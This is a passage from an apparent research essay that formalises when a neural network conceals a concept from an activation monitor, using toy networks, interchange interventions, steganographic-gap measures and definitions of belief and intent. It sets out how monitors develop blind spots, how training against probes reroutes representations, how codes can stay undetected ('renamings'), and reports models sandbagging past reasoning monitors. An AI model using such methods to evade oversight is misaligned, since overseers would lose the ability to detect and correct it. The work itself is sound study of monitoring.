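The copied network has no blind spot. On ordinary runs, the monitor flags every false answer and no true ones, as it does in the direct network. But it reads a copy that the output doesn't need. Changing h₃ from 0 to 1 makes the network behave as though the answer were false, while the score stays at 0. The monitor still works on ordinary runs as long as the copy remains accurate, but the task doesn't reward preserving the copy. Further training could set h₁ to 0 without changing any output, which would turn the copied network into the rerouted one. In the direct network, the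 same change would alter behaviour. An accurate monitor that fails the causal test can therefore become inaccurate with further training, even if the network's outputs stay the same.

In the masked network, h₁ and h₂ always cancel in the monitor's score. The network has two candidates for u, and it helps to describe h₁ and h₂ by half their difference, a = (h₁ − h₂)/2, and half their sum, b = (h₁ + h₂)/2. On ordinary runs, a equals C and b is 0. The output is h₁ = a + b, and the score is 2b.

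With a true answer as the base and a false one as the source, swapping h₁ alone gives the activation (1, 0, 0). This changes both the output and the score to 1, so the monitor flags the answer. Swapping a, the component along (1, −1, 0), gives (1, −1, 0). The output again changes to 1, but the score stays at 0 because it depends only on b. Both swaps have an IIA of 100%, so IIA does not determine whether the monitor reads the used representation causally.

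The two swaps also differ in the activations they produce. On ordinary runs, the masked network produces only (0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and swapping a always gives one of these. Swapping h₁ alone can give (1, 0, 0), which never occurs on an ordinary run. The monitor therefore responds to C only in a state it will never encounter, so the definition cannot replace ordinary reading with causal reading. If it did, someone who chose h₁ as u could conclude that the monitor covers the masked network, even though the monitor misses every false answer.

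The idle network has the same activation as the rerouted one, and the monitor misses C in both. The only difference is that the idle network's output does not depend on h₃, so the network conceals nothing that it uses. An overseer might still prefer a monitor that reads h₃, perhaps because further training could give h₃ a role. Until then, the fact that the monitor misses does not affect what the network does.

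A blind spot is specific to a pair of network and monitor. A monitor that scored h₃ would catch every false answer in the rerouted network but miss every one in the direct network. Fel and colleagues make this dependence explicit by testing five levels of monitoring after training: the original probe, a new linear probe on the same layer, a nonlinear probe on that layer, a probe on another layer, and a separate model that reads the input or output. These tests distinguish a concept that one probe misses from one that is no longer in the layer.

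On this scale, the original monitor fails in the rerouted and masked networks, but a new linear probe would succeed, with weights (0, 0, 1) in the rerouted network and (1, −1, 0) in the masked one. When a monitor has a blind spot in the causal sense, the layer always still encodes the concept. If u controls the output as C should, then u carries information about C, and the later layers already extract it. A suitable monitor could in principle extract it too, though it might have to be nonlinear.

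### Swaps that mislead

A high IIA is necessary for use but does not guarantee it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment in *Parasite Features* to explain why. A language model correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

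An alignment map can nevertheless pair one high-level variable with a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping values along this combined direction moves the activation along both original directions. Replacing the value from a sentence about a man with the value from a sentence about a woman can then change the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model chose plural verbs for women. Sutter and colleagues call such an artefact a parasite feature, because it links a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found one for this rule in Pythia-1B, a real language model, using an alignment map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

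One change makes the idle network show the same effect. Its output is now 1 if h₁ exceeds 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The output is still constant on ordinary runs because h₁ is always 0. We then swap the component along (1, 0, 1), which combines h₃, where C is recorded, with h₁, which can change the output. With a true answer as the base and a false one as the source, the activation becomes (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the output changes to 1. The reverse swap gives (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and an output of 0. Every swap between different values of C therefore gives the output that a network using C would give.

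In this example, ordinary runs expose the mistake. When base and source are both false answers, the swap changes nothing and the output is 0, although the simple model predicts 1. The IIA over all four combinations is therefore 75%. A researcher who tested only swaps between true and false answers would have reported 100%.

Checking ordinary outputs does not help when the model already performs the task. Sutter and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers. A natural hypothesis is that the model computes whether the units digits add up to more than 9, and carries a 1 if they do. For 27 + 64, switching this variable off should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found an alignment map whose swaps had this kind of effect. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random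 dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.

The deletion test suggests that the model can add without the representation that the swaps appeared to locate. The test isn't conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Deletion also can't replace swapping, since Geiger and colleagues point out that deleting a concept tests whether a model uses it but doesn't show how. The use clause is safest when swapping u changes the output as changing C should, and deleting u damages the behaviour that depends on C.

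### Tolerances for real networks

In a trained network, IIA will rarely be exactly 100%, and few monitors are completely blind, so the graded version of the definition sets two tolerances. The tolerance for use is based on approximate abstraction, a notion from Geiger and colleagues, who average the agreement between the network and the simple model over a chosen distribution of interventions. If the average exceeds a cutoff, η, the simple model is an η-approximate abstraction of the network. The graded use clause requires some u with an IIA of at least η.

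A monitor's separation is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, at the threshold that makes the difference largest. The graded reading clause requires a separation of at most δ. With η at 95% and δ at 10 percentage points, a monitor has a blind spot for C if the network has a u with an IIA of at least 95% and the monitor's separation is at most 10 points. A monitor that flags 80% of false answers and 5% of true ones has a separation of at least 75 points, so it has no blind spot by this standard. If it flagged 12% of false answers and 5% of true ones at its best threshold, its separation would be 7 points, low enough to satisfy the reading clause.

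The clause uses the best threshold so that it tests the monitor's score rather than the threshold the monitor happens to use. If h₁ in the direct network were 0.4 instead of 1 for false answers, and the output were adjusted accordingly, the monitor would never flag anything at its threshold of 0.5, but its score would still separate the two cases perfectly. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix this, but no threshold helps with the rerouted network.

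The right value of η depends on how the researcher chooses inputs for the swaps. Swapping a part of the activation that has no effect on the output leaves the output at the base value, which matches the prediction whenever base and source have the same value of C. If true and false answers are equally common, this useless part has an IIA of 50%. If only 10% of answers are false, its IIA is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and a cutoff of 80% would count everything in the network as used. On swaps where base and source have different values of C, the useless part scores 0%. Researchers can report these swaps separately, as long as they also report the ordinary runs that exposed the altered idle network.

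Sampling adds further uncertainty. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats fidelity as an average over inputs and interventions, which researchers can only estimate from the sample they test. If 95 out of 100 random swaps give the predicted output, the true IIA could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, so the result would not establish that the network meets a 95% cutoff.

Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a network works like the direct one on 98% of false answers but like the rerouted one on the remaining 2%, which all concern the same dangerous subject. The monitor catches 98% of false answers overall but none on that subject. Geiger and colleagues mention a measure, from a 2019 paper by Beckers and others, that takes the largest error over the interventions instead of the average. An overseer could also apply the definition separately to each important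 subject. Geiger and colleagues note that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some inputs but allow a looser one for others.

### Why the used part counts as a representation

The use clause identifies a part of the activation that controls the output, but it does not explain why h₃ in the rerouted network should represent the falsehood of an answer, when it could just be a switch that turns on at the same time. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that what an internal state means depends at least in part on its causal role, which consists of what causes it and what it causes. A simple causal model describes this role, so a part of the network can take its content from the variable it implements.

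They say that a state represents a property in a given task if it meets three criteria. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Their example is a version of the task with two pairs of objects, one of which is a pair of faces. An intermediate variable records whether the two faces have the same expression. The variable carries this information, and the correct output depends on it. If both faces are smiling and someone sets the variable to "different", it misrepresents them, and the output will be wrong.

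The toy networks show what the use criterion adds to the information criterion. In the copied network, h₁ and h₃ carry the same information about C, but only h₃ affects the output. By these criteria, h₃ represents C in the task and h₁ does not, even though the monitor relies entirely on h₁. In the idle network, h₃ carries the information but represents nothing for the task, because the network does not use it.

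Misrepresentation matters because a network can be wrong about the very fact the overseer wants to know. Suppose h₃ in the rerouted network is 1 for 5% of true answers and 0 for 5% of false ones. The network then behaves as though some true answers were false and some false ones true. When researchers swap h₃, the output follows the source value of h₃, which matches the source value of C 95% of the time, so the simple model "output = C" has an IIA of 95%.

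A more complicated model could reach an IIA of 100% with a variable that equals C except on the inputs the network gets wrong, where it copies the network's mistakes. But h₃ would then always match the variable, so the network would never misrepresent anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation seems to require a preference for some abstractions over others that may be more exact. They suggest two reasons for such a preference. The larger system might treat the wrong output as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler algorithms might generally predict better.

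Overseers have a further reason to prefer the simple model, because they want to detect C. The tolerance η then allows for the network's own errors and helps locate the source of a monitor's mistakes. A monitor that read h₃ perfectly would still be wrong about 5% of answers, but those mistakes would come from the network.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects one of the three criteria, misrepresentation, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. It also objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation much less general. The definition of concealment still works without the misrepresentation criterion, since none of its clauses mentions misrepresentation. The objection about tasks is harder to avoid, because IIA always measures the effect of a swap on particular outputs for particular inputs. Finding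 that a model uses h₃ when it answers questions about history does not show that it uses h₃ when it writes code.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a similar limit. They would not say that a child's internal state represents sameness in general if the child solves the task with shapes and faces but fails with arrows that point up or down. They also think a good explanation should predict behaviour in new cases, which a causal role established on a narrow set of inputs may not do. Their account also needs to restrict alignment maps, since unrestricted maps can align almost any network with any algorithm.

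### Blind spots that the monitor did not cause

The case of a badly trained monitor tests the dependence clause. Suppose a network has always worked like the rerouted one. An overseer fits a linear probe to a small set of answers, many of them mislabeled, and gets the weights (1, 1, 0). The network uses C and the monitor does not read it, so the monitor has a blind spot. Intuitively, though, the network is not concealing anything, because the blind spot comes from how the overseer trained the monitor.

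Whether the dependence clause gives this answer depends on what it means to remove the monitor. If the comparison removed the monitor entirely, there would be no gap between the network and a monitor, and every blind spot would trivially count as concealment. The comparison must therefore remove only the monitor's influence on the network and then apply the same monitor to the resulting network. In this case, the network would still have used h₃ and the probe would still have missed it, so the gap does not depend on the monitor.

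Now suppose the network began like the direct one, and training that penalised high monitor scores turned it into the rerouted one. Without the monitor's influence, the network would still use h₁, and the same monitor would read it. This gap does depend on the monitor, so it counts as concealment.

The two histories end with identical networks and monitors, so no probe, swap or behavioural test of the finished network could tell the histories apart. The use and reading clauses describe the network as it is, but the dependence clause concerns how it came to be that way. To test the dependence clause, researchers need training records or a comparison network. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the related point that if one model imitates another imperfectly, an evaluator can learn that the two differ, but not that one of them is concealing something.

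Fel and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that the dependence clause requires. They trained two language models to avoid harmful answers, then checked how well a probe from before training still recognised harmfulness. They measured the probability that the probe scores a random harmful answer higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. When training could change the activations directly through the probe's score, this probability fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. A new linear probe still reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the activations still contained the information. When training included no penalty for harmfulness, the original probe stayed at 0.87.

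The comparison is good evidence that using the monitor in training made it worse at reading harmfulness, though each setting was run only once. It does not establish concealment in the full sense, because the retrained probe shows only that harmfulness remained readable, not that the models used the representation it found. Using a monitor in training also does not always create a gap. When Fel and colleagues used the same probe's score only as a reward for the generated text, the original probe stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

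The comparison network must have the same training in every other respect, including its length. Training on an unrelated task can change a representation so that an old probe no longer reads it correctly, which would produce a blind spot even without the monitor's influence. Runs also differ by chance. If nine out of ten networks trained with the monitor have a blind spot, but only one out of ten trained without it does, the monitor probably accounts for about eight of the nine, assuming it never prevents a blind spot. The dependence clause holds in most of these nine networks, but the experiment may not reveal which one is the exception.

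A single comparison can also give the wrong answer when there are several monitors. Suppose training penalises the scores of two monitors that both read h₁ + h₂, and either penalty alone would have moved C to h₃. If we remove only one monitor's influence, the gap remains, so neither monitor seems responsible for it. The solution is to remove both influences together, much as Ward and colleagues' test for intention treats an agent's several reasons as a set.

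A monitor can affect which representation the deployed network uses even if no training run includes the monitor. Suppose developers train ten networks without it, and nine work like the direct network and one like the rerouted network. The developers then test all ten with the monitor, which flags nine, and deploy the one it didn't flag. If they had chosen at random, they would have had a 90% chance of deploying a network that the monitor could read. The blind spot in the deployed system therefore depends on the monitor, so the definition counts it as concealment. This is true even though no network changed in response to the monitor and the developers were trying to pick the safest one.

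Some people may find this too broad, because "concealment" usually suggests a purpose. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" to the more common "obfuscation" because they do not want to attribute intentions to a training algorithm that only moves information wherever doing so keeps reducing the error. The dependence clause requires no intention. Under it, the network's representation is somewhat like a moth's colouring, which exists because birds ate the more visible moths, whether or not any moth tried to hide.

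## Defining concealment by the information a monitor misses

Under a simpler definition, a network conceals a fact from a monitor if the network's activations differ depending on whether the fact holds, but the monitor cannot detect the difference or cannot use it. This definition does not consider which information the network uses in its computation, so applying it requires no interventions, only recorded activations and an account of what the monitor can distinguish.

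### What an observer can tell apart

Ahmed Mahran gives such an account in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. An observer's partition divides inputs into cells, and two inputs share a cell if the observer cannot tell them apart. Anything the observer computes from what it perceives, such as a verdict or a flag, must be the same for every input in a cell.

In Mahran's example, each input is a worked solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible inputs. A judge who reads only the final answer groups these into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. The judge tests a model by sending it a solution and accepting any reply with the same final answer. A model that also reads the reasoning can pass by always returning the valid solution with that answer, and its replies never reveal that it noticed a flaw. A model that misreads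 8 as 3 must give the same reply to solutions ending in 8 and in 3 when their reasoning is alike, so it fails on at least one of them.

Passing therefore shows that a model distinguishes at least as much as the judge does, but it doesn't rule out that the model distinguishes more. An overseer who treated failure as a sign of concealment would flag the model that misreads digits and miss the one that hides what it noticed. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator exploits a similar limit by giving the answers its evaluator expects.

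Probes have the same limit, although they read activations instead of replies. Two activations that get different scores from a probe must differ, so the network distinguishes the inputs that produced them, but if the scores are equal, the network may or may not distinguish the inputs. For example, the monitor from the toy networks, which computes h₁ + h₂, scores (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) all as 0. In the rerouted network, the first comes from a true answer and the second from a false one.

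A probe can prove that a distinction is absent from a layer only if it gives a different score to every activation the network can produce. A linear probe, which reduces thousands of numbers to one, will rarely meet this condition. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a probe may have low accuracy because the information is missing or because the probe is not expressive enough to extract it.

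### When a monitor is blind to a code

Mahran also asks when a monitor can detect that a sender is using a code. The sender replaces each item it would normally produce with an encoded one, and a detector sees only which of the monitor's cells a single item falls in. The monitor is blind to the code if every such detector fires equally often on encoded and ordinary items. Mahran proves this happens exactly when the code leaves the frequency of every cell unchanged. He writes about outputs, but the proof applies to anything a monitor receives one item at a time, including activations.

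Suppose a network would normally produce (C, 0, 0), like the direct network, but a code changes this to (1 − C, 0, 0). The monitor now flags every true answer and no false ones. Whether anyone can detect the code from the flags depends on how common false answers are.

| Share of answers that are false | Share flagged without the code | Share flagged with the code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
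| 10% | 10% | 90% |

With equal numbers of true and false answers, the monitor cannot detect the code, because a flag is equally likely with and without it. If only 10% of answers are false, the flag alone detects the code with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. An overseer who checked some flagged answers by hand would find the problem in both cases, but the theorem covers only detectors that use only the monitor's cells.

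A second theorem shows that a code stays hidden under every distribution of inputs exactly when it never moves an item from one of the monitor's cells to another. Mahran calls such codes renamings. Changing (C, 0, 0) to (C, 0, M), where M is one bit of a hidden message, is a renaming because the monitor ignores the third entry. A code that depends on balanced frequencies is more likely to be detected, since the mix of topics and users changes after deployment. A renaming is guaranteed to stay hidden only from detectors that examine one item at a time, because a pattern across many items may reveal it.

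A monitor can have a blind spot for C without being blind to the code. When training turns the direct network into the rerouted one, the monitor stops reading C, but the change leaves a trace because the share of flagged answers falls from 50% to zero. Mahran expects such a trace whenever a sender simply minimises a monitor's score. He predicts that codes trained to escape detection across varied inputs will instead approach renamings. The trace is ambiguous, though, because the flags would also disappear if the network stopped giving false answers. To interpret it, the overseer needs some idea of how an honest network would behave.

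### What a second channel can add

Adding a monitor helps only if it distinguishes two inputs that none of the existing monitors can distinguish. A monitor that scores 2h₁ + 2h₂ adds nothing to one that scores h₁ + h₂. One that scores h₁ − h₂ would expose the masked network, but it and the h₁ + h₂ monitor would both still miss C in the rerouted network.

Mahran uses this idea to limit what a model can hide when it controls one source of information about itself. Suppose a software agent changes either a program or its tests, either to repair a fault or to plant one. The agent reports what it changed and why. A system log, which the agent cannot alter, records only which file changed. If the agent planted a fault in the program, it can claim to have repaired one there, because the log would be the same in both cases, but the log would contradict a claim that it changed only the tests.

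The general result, the redundancy bound, is that a model can make an overseer mistake one situation for another exactly when the channel it controls gives different readings in the two situations and every other channel gives the same reading in both. The bound holds only if the overseer checks that the channels agree, and the other channels keep giving their true readings whatever the model does in the channel it controls.

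A model's written reasoning and its final answer do not meet this requirement, since the model writes both. Mahran cites experiments by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025), who instructed models to underperform on tests while a monitor compared their reasoning with their answers. Among successful attempts to underperform, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did. According to Mahran, most informed attempts still failed to get past the monitor because the models knew it would read their output, but knew too little about how it would read their reasoning. Most models were also less successful at underperforming when they tried to hide it. Mahran thinks this fits the fact that the reasoning and the answer come from the same computation, so changing one can disturb the other.

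According to Mahran, an interpretability probe can serve as an independent channel only to the extent that the model cannot shape the activations the probe reads. This condition matters most when training has used the probe's score, because the training may have changed those activations. The partition does not show whether the condition holds. The monitor separates true from false answers equally well in the direct and copied networks, but h₁ can change on its own without affecting the output only in the copied network. To judge how independent a probe is, an overseer therefore has to ask the causal question of what would happen if the activation changed.

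### Usable information

A partition records whether an observer could distinguish two inputs, but not how difficult the calculation would be. Shannon's measure of information also ignores this difficulty. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio point out that a layer cannot contain information about the input that the layer before it lacked. But they found that linear probes predict an image's category better from deeper layers. Each layer may discard information while making what remains easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare this with a picture and a printout of its file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person can quickly recognise a danger only in the picture.

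Xu and others proposed a measure in 2020 that takes difficulty into account. It depends on a family of decoders, which are the procedures an agent is able to carry out. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, generalise the measure from predictions to any task with a score. The usable information in a message is

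best average score with the message − best average score without it

where "best" means the best that any decoder in the family can achieve. An encrypted message has no usable information for someone without the key, even if it contains the whole answer.

Anwar and colleagues use the idea of usable information to define steganography, the practice of hiding messages in content that looks ordinary. Traditional methods, including Mahran's detectors, look for differences between a suspicious message and innocent ones, but nobody has a collection of a language model's reasoning that is known to be innocent. Anwar and colleagues instead compare a receiver, which may know the code, with a trusted overseer of similar ability that does not know it. The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the overseer's.

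Suppose the task is to say which side of a coin is up, and the receiver and the overseer are each right half the time without the message. With it, the receiver is always right and the overseer is right 60% of the time. The message raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the overseer's by 10, so the gap is 40 points. Dividing by the receiver's 50 points gives a normalised gap of 0.8, the fraction of the receiver's advantage that the overseer cannot obtain. A message can have a large gap even if it is statistically identical to innocent messages, because the gap depends on what agents can do with the message.

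### Testing the gap

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they introduced themselves. In one experiment, they trained three versions of a small language model to follow a series of coin flips. The first version reasoned in ordinary words. The second wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. They then gave one version's reasoning to another and asked it for the coin's final state.

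The normalised gap was about zero when the same version served as receiver and overseer. It was 0.92 when the receiver used four codewords and the overseer had learned none. The number of unfamiliar words did not alone determine the gap. Of two overseers that each lacked two codewords, the one that knew the other two words of the four-word code had a gap of 0.29, while the one that knew neither word of the two-word code had a gap of 0.70. Giving overseers more time to reason about the two-word code reduced the gap, because they worked out the code more often. These results show that the measure responds as intended to known codes, but they do not show how often models invent their own.

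Another experiment used a model much like the one that described disfavoured loan applicants in harsher language. The trained model and an untrained overseer both predicted the loan decision from the summary with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. By this definition the harsh tone is not steganography, because any capable reader can use it. But a filter that checked only for explicit mentions of nationality would detect nothing in the same summary, so the gap measured against that filter would be positive.

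A weak overseer can produce a gap even if nobody is hiding anything. In one of Anwar and colleagues' examples, the message is a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A receiver that sets a sensible threshold is right about 69% of the time, while an overseer that always answers "yes" is right half the time, so the gap is 19 points even though there is no code. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with overseers of different abilities, since a gap that persists with a capable overseer is better evidence of a code. A positive gap does not show that the sender meant to hide anything, and the gap measure has no counterpart to the dependence clause of the causal definition.

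The measure can also miss hidden information. A watermark that identifies the company behind a text produces no gap on a task where the company's identity is irrelevant. More worryingly, a hidden bit may be useful only in combination with another fact. Suppose the bit equals the correct yes-or-no answer (1 for yes) when the hour is even and its opposite when the hour is odd. If a test does not give the time, the bit is worthless even to a receiver that can decrypt it, so the gap is zero. After deployment, the receiver can look at a clock and recover the answer. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of test tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them but a positive gap on another task. Adding tasks to the list can therefore reduce the range of messages that the measure misses but cannot eliminate it.

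### The later layers as receiver

Anwar and colleagues apply the gap to text written by models. Although they do not claim this, one could extend their definition to activations by treating the activation as the message, the later layers as the receiver and the monitor as the overseer. This extension suits one of their requirements well, since researchers can record an activation and give the same copy to the later layers and the monitor.

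Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) have already treated part of a network as a receiver, in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They argue that researchers should measure how much information a component could extract by using a probe with the same architecture. They studied attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different words. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical structure on average, and that a probe built like an attention head could extract up to 28.0 of those bits from the activations of the language model BERT. But none of BERT's own trained heads produced a pattern that closely resembled the grammatical structure. This does not show that BERT ignores grammar, because several heads may use the structure jointly. Pimentel and colleagues conclude only that BERT's heads could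 use the information, and leave open whether they do.

The same distinction applies to the proposed extension. If the receiver's family contains every function the later layers could compute with different weights, the gap measures what the network could use. If the receiver is the later layers with their actual weights, the gap measures how much their output reveals about C. The table compares both versions with the partition and causal views on the five toy networks. True and false answers are equally common, so the receiver and monitor are each right half the time without the activation, and the largest possible gap is 50 percentage points.

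| Network | Does the monitor separate C = 0 from C = 1? | Gap if the later layers can be retrained | Gap with the later layers fixed | Blind spot on the causal view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | 0 | 0 | No |
| Copied | Yes | 0 | 0 | No |
| Rerouted | No | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Masked | No | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Idle | No | 50 | 0 | No |

With the later layers fixed, the gap agrees with the causal view about blind spots in all five networks. This is because replacing the whole activation in a base run with the activation from a source run makes the later layers produce the source's output. If that output reveals C, the whole activation satisfies the use clause. Interventions on smaller parts can then locate the representation that carries C. They also show that the monitor in the copied network reads a part the output does not depend on, which neither version of the gap reveals.

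The table also assumes that the monitor is fixed, as it would be in a deployed system. If the overseer could fit a new linear probe to the same layer, the probe would read C perfectly in every network, and all the gaps would disappear. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline. With the monitor's score as the baseline, their method would measure the usable information about C that the activation contains and the score does not. This would be zero in the direct and copied networks and one bit in the other three.

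### Unused information

The partition view treats the idle and rerouted networks alike, since both have the activation (0, 0, C) and the monitor confuses the same cases in both. The best argument for this verdict is that the overseer wants to know whether an answer is false, and h₃ contains that information in both networks. A monitor that read h₃ would catch every false answer in the idle network too, even though nothing in that network depends on h₃. Researchers may also be wrong to call a representation idle, because they can test only some of the outputs and situations in which the network might use it.

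The reason to separate the two networks is that activations contain a lot of information the network never uses. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later computation never accesses. Pimentel and colleagues cite an argument that a language model's representations of a sentence encode as much about a property such as its grammar as the sentence itself does. If all of this information counted, every network would conceal an enormous number of facts from every simple monitor. Restricting the definition to information the network could extract only partly helps. *Representation in large language models* requires a representation to carry information and the system to be able to exploit it, and suggests probes as a simple test of both conditions. The idle network's h₃ would pass that test, since a probe can read it perfectly.

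A defender of the partition view can reply that the overseer chooses C in advance, so the other facts do not matter. This makes the definition manageable, but it still classifies two networks the same way when they would respond differently to the same repair. If the network's output is a tendency to change the subject after a false answer, setting h₃ to 0 would remove the tendency from the rerouted network but leave the idle network's behaviour unchanged. The partition view is therefore better for finding out what an overseer could learn from a layer, while the causal view is better for finding out which of the facts a monitor misses affect the network's behaviour.

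## Can definitions of belief and intent apply to internal variables?

Neither the causal view nor the partition view includes intent. The behavioural definitions do, but they describe a player's moves in a game, and a network can get past a monitor without changing any observable move. One way to keep intent is to apply the behavioural definitions to variables inside the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's internals already assume that internal states, and not just behaviour and its effect on users, help determine whether a system deceives.

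### Moving the war game inside the network

In the war game of Sahbane and colleagues, a signaller S hides its weakness from a target T by defending both when it is weak and when it is strong. Each part of the game has a counterpart in a monitored network.

| In the war game | Inside the network |
|---|---|
| S, which sends the signal | The network |
| T, which attacks or holds off | The monitor, which flags or does not flag |
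| "S is strong" | "This answer is true", or C = 0 |
| S's move | The way the activation encodes C |
| No attack | No flag |

Suppose the rerouted network, whose activation is (0, 0, C), gives a false answer. The activation is then (0, 0, 1), so the monitor's score, h₁ + h₂, is 0 and it raises no flag. The monitor responds as it would to (0, 0, 0), the plain encoding of a true answer, and it would have responded differently to (1, 0, 0), the plain encoding of a false one. By the behavioural definition, it therefore falsely believes that the answer is true. "Belief" is a stretch for a formula with two weights, but the word matters little because an overseer who trusts the monitor will form the same false belief.

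Deception also requires that the network itself not believe the answer is true. The obvious internal counterpart of the network's belief is a representation of C, here with value 1, that the network uses. This internal definition shares a weakness with the behavioural one, which implied that S had no belief about its own strength because it defended either way. Even if S were a neural network containing a record of its strength, swapping that record from "weak" to "strong" would leave S's move unchanged, so by the test for use, S would not be using it. The swap would change S's move only in a game where T is certain not to attack. An internal definition of belief therefore has to cover circumstances that may never occur, just as the behavioural one does. Concealment from a monitor is an easier case, because C controls some other output on ordinary runs, such as a tendency to change the subject.

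*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists use and three other criteria, all of which are matters of degree. A representation should be accurate on subjects the model knows about, coherent in which claims it marks as true, and uniform, meaning that the same pattern marks truth in many domains. In the copied network, h₁ is accurate but unused. A network with one pattern for false answers about history and another for false answers about code would fail on uniformity. A probe fitted to the history answers would then miss the false answers about code, even if the monitor had never influenced the network.

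According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), beliefs generally cannot exist entirely apart from desires, even on theories that identify beliefs with internal representations. It is also doubtful, according to the paper, that representations count as beliefs if they don't guide behaviour stably across prompts. Applying definitions of belief and intent to internal variables has so far produced something like a belief about C, but nothing like a desire to avoid being flagged.

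### A guarantee that no flag will follow

Applied to encodings, Ward and colleagues' test for intention is whether the plain encoding, (C, 0, 0), would do as well as the rerouted one if it were guaranteed that no flag would follow. Suppose the network scores 1 for its task and loses 1 for each flag. Half of its answers are false, and rerouting lowers the score by 0.1 because it takes up capacity that the task could use. The average scores are as follows.

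| Encoding | Monitor can flag | No flag guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rerouted | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rerouted encoding is better than the plain one while the monitor can raise flags, but worse once it cannot. Whoever chose the rerouted encoding therefore intended to prevent flags, but it is difficult to say who chose it.

The test requires a decision variable and a utility variable. A forward pass, the computation of a network's output from its input, has no variable labeled as either. Training has already fixed the formula for every neuron. The rewards and penalties in the example are part of the training algorithm, and the finished network need not contain any trace of them.

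Disconnecting the monitor from a finished network makes a flag impossible, but it doesn't change the network's activations on the same inputs. The monitor's score is computed from the activations and does not affect them. Agents in Ward and colleagues' framework can respond to a guarantee because they adopt their policies in light of it. In a test on a network, the guarantee has to change something that comes before the encoding, such as the training process that set the weights or an internal variable that represents whether a flag is likely.

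### Intent in training

Training fits the framework well. Ward and colleagues allow for a single decision, which they say is enough to model supervised learning. In training, the decision is the choice of weights, and the utility is the reward minus the penalties. The guarantee is retraining the network with the penalty for flags switched off. If the retrained network has the plain encoding, the original training chose the rerouted encoding to prevent flags.

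The dependence clause of the causal definition already requires this comparison, so intent in this sense adds nothing to the definition. This kind of intent also describes the training process rather than an aim of the finished network. The rerouted network would still put C in h₃ after deployment, even if the developers had removed the monitor.

Because training improves a network in small steps, the result can depend on when the penalty stops. Suppose the network performs equally well with the plain encoding and the rerouted one. If the developers remove the penalty before training begins, the network learns the plain encoding, which suggests that training selected the rerouted encoding to prevent flags. If they remove it after the network has moved C to h₃, nothing pushes C back, which suggests the opposite. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test agrees with their utility-based definition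 only for agents that always adopt the best policy, and training may not produce such agents. The guarantee should therefore be in place before the encoding forms.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intent from the algorithm's design. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. Developers who penalise flags usually want fewer false answers, so hidden false answers are an unintended side effect by this standard, even though the training process passes the guarantee test for preventing flags. This approach helps assign responsibility to people, but an overseer cannot use it to predict how the deployed network will respond to a new monitor.

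### Intent within a run

A stronger claim about the network itself requires an encoding that changes between runs depending on what the network represents about the monitor. Let M be an internal variable that is 1 when the network represents that a monitor is reading its activations, perhaps because the prompt resembles a safety test. Suppose the activation is (C(1 − M), 0, CM) and the output is h₁ + h₃, which always equals C. C appears in h₁, where the monitor can read it, when M is 0, and in h₃ when M is 1. If a researcher sets M to 0 during a run with a false answer, the activation becomes (1, 0, 0) and the monitor flags it.

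Dependence on M still isn't enough for an intention to avoid flags, because the network might respond reflexively to any sign of monitoring. A second variable, F, separates the two possibilities. It is 1 when the network represents that the monitor can raise a flag. The table shows how three networks would encode C.

| Network | No monitor (M = 0) | Monitor able to flag (M = 1, F = 1) | Monitor unable to flag (M = 1, F = 0) |
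|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Rerouted | Rerouted | Rerouted |
| Reflex | Plain | Rerouted | Rerouted |
| Flag-sensitive | Plain | Rerouted | Plain |

Only the flag-sensitive network passes the guarantee test within a run. The reflex network hides C even from a monitor that it represents as unable to flag anything. The fixed network may have acquired its encoding because of the monitor, but its present computation does not respond to a monitor. Training could have produced any of the three, so the fact that a behavior originated in training does not rule out intent at run time.

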